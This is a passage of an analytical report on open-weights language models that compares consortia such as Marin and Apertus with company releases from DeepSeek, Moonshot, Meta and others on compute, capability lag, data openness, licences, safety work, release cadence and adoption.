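| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 120% |
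| Apertus 70B | Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 250% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 390% |

Marin announced a slightly higher figure for its 535B run, about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, perhaps because the rule leaves out the compute used for attention. By either figure, Marin's ten-person team used as much compute for one model as DeepSeek did for V4-Flash. Runs on strangers' machines used much less. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 20 times as much compute as Covenant-72B and nearly 380 times as much as Pluralis-8B.

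Companies can afford several such runs. DeepSeek trained two V4 models for the same release, and together they took about five times as much compute as Marin's 535B run. The table also leaves out post-training. DeepSeek post-trained a separate specialist model for each of several subjects, such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

Moonshot's newest large models are bigger still. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. If Moonshot used only as much text as it did for K2, pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, nearly four times as many as Marin's run.

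More compute does not guarantee a stronger model. Training Apertus took twice as much compute as training Kimi K2, which came out two months earlier, yet the Apertus base model was only about as good as a Llama model from 2024. Moonshot, which developed K2, presented it as state-of-the-art. K2 has a trillion parameters in total, so it can store much more than Apertus while using fewer than half as many parameters for each token. Moonshot also trained K2 with reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. The Swiss team behind Apertus had other goals, such as covering a thousand languages and leaving out text whose publishers objected.

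### How far behind the models are

The best measurement of a consortium's lag is the estimate that Snowball trails the best open-weights models of its size by nine to fifteen months. The Marin team made this estimate by ranking Snowball and comparable models on each test in a public list and averaging each model's ranks. Feuer reports an average rank of 8.13 for Snowball and 8.93 for GPT-OSS, an open-weights model from OpenAI (lower is better). The averages would have to differ by more than 4.14 before chance became an unlikely explanation, so the two models are effectively level. OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, almost fifteen months before Snowball, which fits the upper end of the estimate.

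The team also adjusted the ranks for the compute each model had used. Snowball then came first with an average rank of 5.18, though its lead over the second model was not statistically significant. Feuer calls the science behind this adjustment immature. If the adjustment is roughly right, Marin's methods are about as efficient as the companies', and Snowball trails their models largely because it had less compute. Alibaba used fourteen times as much for Qwen3-8B.

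Neglecting one kind of training text can also lower a model's average score enough to make it look weaker than it is at most tasks. The model card for Marin 32B compares it with two company models that the team's other comparisons left out, Google's Gemma 3 27B and NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 12B v2. Marin averaged 65.2% on the card's 19 tests, about the same as Gemma (65.1%). Nemotron, with less than half as many parameters, averaged 68.6%. A single mathematics test, on which Nemotron scored 68.3% and Marin 15.3%, accounts for about four-fifths of Nemotron's lead. Marin did better on everyday reasoning tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

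The best open-weights models are much closer to the best closed ones. Mozilla's estimate of about four months has two main sources. One is an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests, on which open models have trailed by eight points on average, or about four months. The other uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Mozilla found that the best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and that the closed models' limit had been doubling every 5.5 months:

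lag = 5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

The result depends on the doubling time as much as on the gap between the models. If closed models doubled their limit every four months, the same gap would amount to only 3.2 months. Mozilla estimates that open models' limit doubles every 3.9 months. At the rates Mozilla estimates, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Mozilla uses a simplified version of METR's method, and a few new releases could change either trend.

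DeepSeek's own estimate is similar. Its report puts V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. On 1 September the gap on Epoch's index was five points, well below the average. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights five weeks earlier, and Mozilla notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. By mid-October several companies, including Meta, had released strong new closed models.

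The gap also varies by task. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of agents working in a computer terminal, compared with 88.8 for the closed model Sol. But graders with professional expertise rated Claude Fable 5's work 92 Elo points above K3's, which corresponds to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. Mozilla took most of the scores in its comparison from the models' developers.

Reports conflict on how open models compare with closed ones on very long documents. In one test, a model has to find several facts hidden in a million tokens of text. Mozilla reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 41%. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat the same Gemini model on academic tests of long documents. Marin is further behind because, according to Dial, it trained its 535B model on passages of at most about 65,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 accept a million tokens.

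American open-weights models trail the Chinese ones. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) agreed that it was the most capable US open-weights model but ranked it behind Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, both released that summer. He added that without Muse Spark Open and a new model from Reflection AI, more than 20 Chinese open-weights models would have been better than the best Western one.

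Snowball's lag is measured against models of similar size, while the four-month gap between open and closed models is between the strongest models of any size, so the two can't be added together. Marin's 535B model will allow a more direct comparison after post-training.

### What each release includes

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases, which represent the models most people use, came with its data recipe. Marin has published its recipe. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) explains how the team chose the text for its latest large run, and links to the list of sources, the processing code and the results of the experiments.

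The team started with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens and removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates. It then deleted every document that shared a sequence of 13 words with a test question or answer, which removed another 13.66 billion tokens. It sorted the rest into 200 groups, one for each combination of 40 topics and five levels of quality. To decide how often to draw on each group, the team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test scores from the mixture.

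An outsider can check this work or change it. For example, an exact search for 13 words misses a test question that somebody has reworded or translated, but a researcher who suspects such a leak can run a looser search on the same datasets. Nobody outside Moonshot can do that for Kimi K3, although the company released a technical report and three pieces of its training software along with the weights, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

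NVIDIA comes closest to the consortia. Brand and Lambert write that the vast majority of the data for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model, is open. In *Why NVIDIA builds open models*, Lambert also lists NVIDIA datasets for post-training, including tasks for reinforcement learning, which open groups need most. But NVIDIA withheld some of the data, so outsiders cannot rule out that a particular test question was in the training text.

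The consortia also depend on data that companies publish. Marin 32B's training text included Nemotron-CC, NVIDIA's filtered collection of web pages, and Held says that a handful of open labs supplied most of the 25 trillion tokens. If these labs stopped publishing data, Marin could keep using the existing collections but would have to gather newer text itself.

### Licences

Most consortia use the Apache 2.0 licence, as do some companies. The Canadian company Cohere previously prohibited commercial use of its models but switched to Apache with Command A+ in 2026. Brand and Lambert welcome this, but point out that Apache is a software licence and does not really cover weights.

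The Linux Foundation introduced OpenMDW in 2025 to fill this gap. It is one licence for everything a developer chooses to release with a model, such as weights, code, documentation and data, and it also deals with the text the model produces. OpenMDW (2026), which promotes the licence, counted 48 groups of releases under it, 30 of them from NVIDIA, so the licence still depends heavily on one company.

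| Licence | Examples | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Marin 32B, Covenant-72B, Prelude 9B, Command A+ | Free to use, change and redistribute, including commercially |
| OpenMDW | New Nemotron models, Arcee's Trinity, Poolside's Laguna 2.1 | The same freedoms, for all the materials in a release |
| Muse Model License | Muse Spark Open | Credit on products; separate agreement for large companies; rules on acceptable use |
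| Amazon's licence | Ergo | A share of some users' revenue; rules on acceptable use |

Lambert says Meta's licence contains nearly every restriction he has criticised over the years. A product that uses the model must display "Built with Muse". A company that earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement before it deploys the model in a product. Internal use and research remain free.

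The conditions also cover the model's outputs, so a consortium that used Muse Spark Open to write training text could not be sure it was allowed to publish that text under the Apache licence. Lambert expects many people to ignore Meta's licence and the company to pursue only the worst violations. A startup may accept that risk, but a public consortium that promises lawful data can hardly rely on lax enforcement.

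It can be unclear which licence applies to a model, so a careful user has to read the licence itself. Yicai described Kimi K3's licence as a modified version of the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence, while Moonshot's own model card lists a "Kimi K3 License". OpenMDW's researchers found another model whose page listed a different licence from the one in its files.

Lambert thinks that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt, but that complicated terms are an unnecessary risk for companies trying to win back users.

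### Safety work before release

Marin states on the model card for its 32B model that the model "has not undergone safety tuning or evaluation". It recommends caution and advises against letting the model act fully on its own. Like other base models, the model can produce harmful text, either on request or by accident.

Meta did much more. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because it was releasing the weights, tested the model for the most severe risks, and concluded that it met the company's thresholds for release. Meta set those thresholds and judged the results itself, and it published the weights before its full evaluation report. Lambert estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on an index of general ability by about one point, a small drop. In the model card, Meta still recommends adding further safeguards around the model.

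DeepSeek has published less about safety. The table of contents of its V4 report lists evaluations of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding, but none of safety, though DeepSeek may have run such tests without describing them there. Companies therefore do not always report more safety work than consortia, and Marin's blunt statement at least gives users clear information about safety.

Safety training helps honest users of an open-weights model, who want one that doesn't produce harmful text by accident. But anyone can cheaply remove that training, so to judge the danger from other users, a developer has to test what the model can do without it.

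Skipping such tests is easier to justify for Marin's 32B model than for the 535B model, whose training text includes agentic, coding and scientific data, according to Open Athena. Marin's openness lets outsiders test the model's checkpoints before the final version exists. But those checkpoints come without safeguards, so people who want to misuse the model can use them instead of any safer version that Marin releases later.

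### How dependable the suppliers are

A company can abruptly change course, as Meta did when it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and then turned to closed models. Brand and Lambert say that Meta's reasons for giving Llama away had never been very clear and "ultimately did not hold". Scott (2026) reports in *Meta (NASDAQ: META) Launches Muse Glimmer Model* that the company released a new open-weights model on 10 August 2026, while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for changes to American policy on such models. Developers who had built on Llama 4 had waited sixteen months for it, about as long as Marin took to train four models of increasing size.

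Muse Spark Open followed in October. Meta has not gone back to releasing the weights of its best models, although *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a reversal. Lambert thinks the model is a safety-trained version of Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta had already replaced with version 1.3. Days before the release, Meta had also introduced a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder.

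The next two leading American open-weights models came from companies that few people had expected to produce them. On 5 November Thinking Machines Lab, a member of the Nemotron Coalition, released Inkling 2 Small, which Lambert called the best Western open-weights model in a while, though far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon overtook it with Ergo on 1 December. On the podcast, Brand and Lambert were surprised that Amazon had released a model at all, because it had closed its AGI laboratory in July.

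Three companies in turn held the lead among American open-weights models within seven weeks. Customers could not have planned around any of these releases, but those willing to switch would have had a better model each time. Companies as a group have been a steadier source of models than any single company or any consortium so far. This weakens the case for consortia as suppliers but does not remove it, because a change in law or chip prices could affect many companies at once.

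The Chinese developers release models more often than the consortia do. Alibaba released Qwen 3 seven months after Qwen 2.5. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, then K2.6, K2.7-Code, K3 and K3.1 Pro within about fifteen months. When neither Moonshot nor Zhipu had released a major model for two or three months, Lambert reported that people across the industry were asking where they had gone. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro within days of that report, and Interconnects had an episode about it on 25 October.

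DeepSeek published its V4 report in June and a smaller successor in September, and Interconnects covered an update of that model in October. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the successor's base model matches V4-Pro's in the company's internal tests, with only 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. A large model can therefore lose its advantage to a much smaller one in about three months. A consortium's model may fall behind during two months of post-training.

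Frequent releases do not protect users from higher prices. On 16 August, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first price increase Mozilla recorded for an open-weights model. Customers can switch to another company that runs the same weights, but Lambert points out that chips are so scarce that these companies hardly compete on price.

Governments may become another source of open-weights models. In August the US Department of Energy chose the startup Arcee as the first industry partner for its Genesis Open Models Initiative. According to OpenMDW's article, the department and Arcee are building a scientific model of about a trillion parameters with the national laboratories and plan to release it openly. If they succeed, the model will be larger than any that a public consortium has trained.

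### Who uses which models

In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Most open-model use is of models made by companies. In the first week of August, DeepSeek became the developer whose models were used most on OpenRouter, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Marin 32B's page showed 2,272 downloads in a month. Apertus had four million downloads in its first year, a monthly average well over a hundred times as high.

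Country of origin also affects adoption. Lambert finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. A Western consortium might benefit from this preference, but only if its model can compete on ability.

Open models earn little compared with how much people use them. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, drawing on Mozilla's figures, puts their share at a third of usage and 4% of revenue. Developers also put open models into finished products less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points. When asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 26% security or legal compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

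Better test scores alone would not win a consortium many commercial users, because businesses also want somebody to run the model, fix faults and meet their security requirements. Meta had seven hosting services ready on the day it released Muse Spark Open, and providers of closed models offer the usual security and privacy certifications. A team of ten cannot do all this while training a new model.

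A business also has little reason to accept a weaker model. If a support assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and a free alternative answers 95%, switching halves the number of mistakes. The first model's training record does not make up for the extra mistakes unless the business has to prove where the data came from.

Researchers often need a model's training data and checkpoints more than they need the most capable model. For example, a researcher may want to know whether a model solves a mathematics problem by reasoning or because it saw the solution in training. Kimi K3 may solve many more problems than Marin's model, but the researcher can search only Marin's training text for the solution. The researcher can also test Marin's earlier checkpoints to see when the ability appeared.

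However, studying advanced abilities requires a large model. The 535B model's weights take up more than a terabyte at 16 bits per weight, so many university groups will not be able to run it on their own machines, let alone repeat part of its training.
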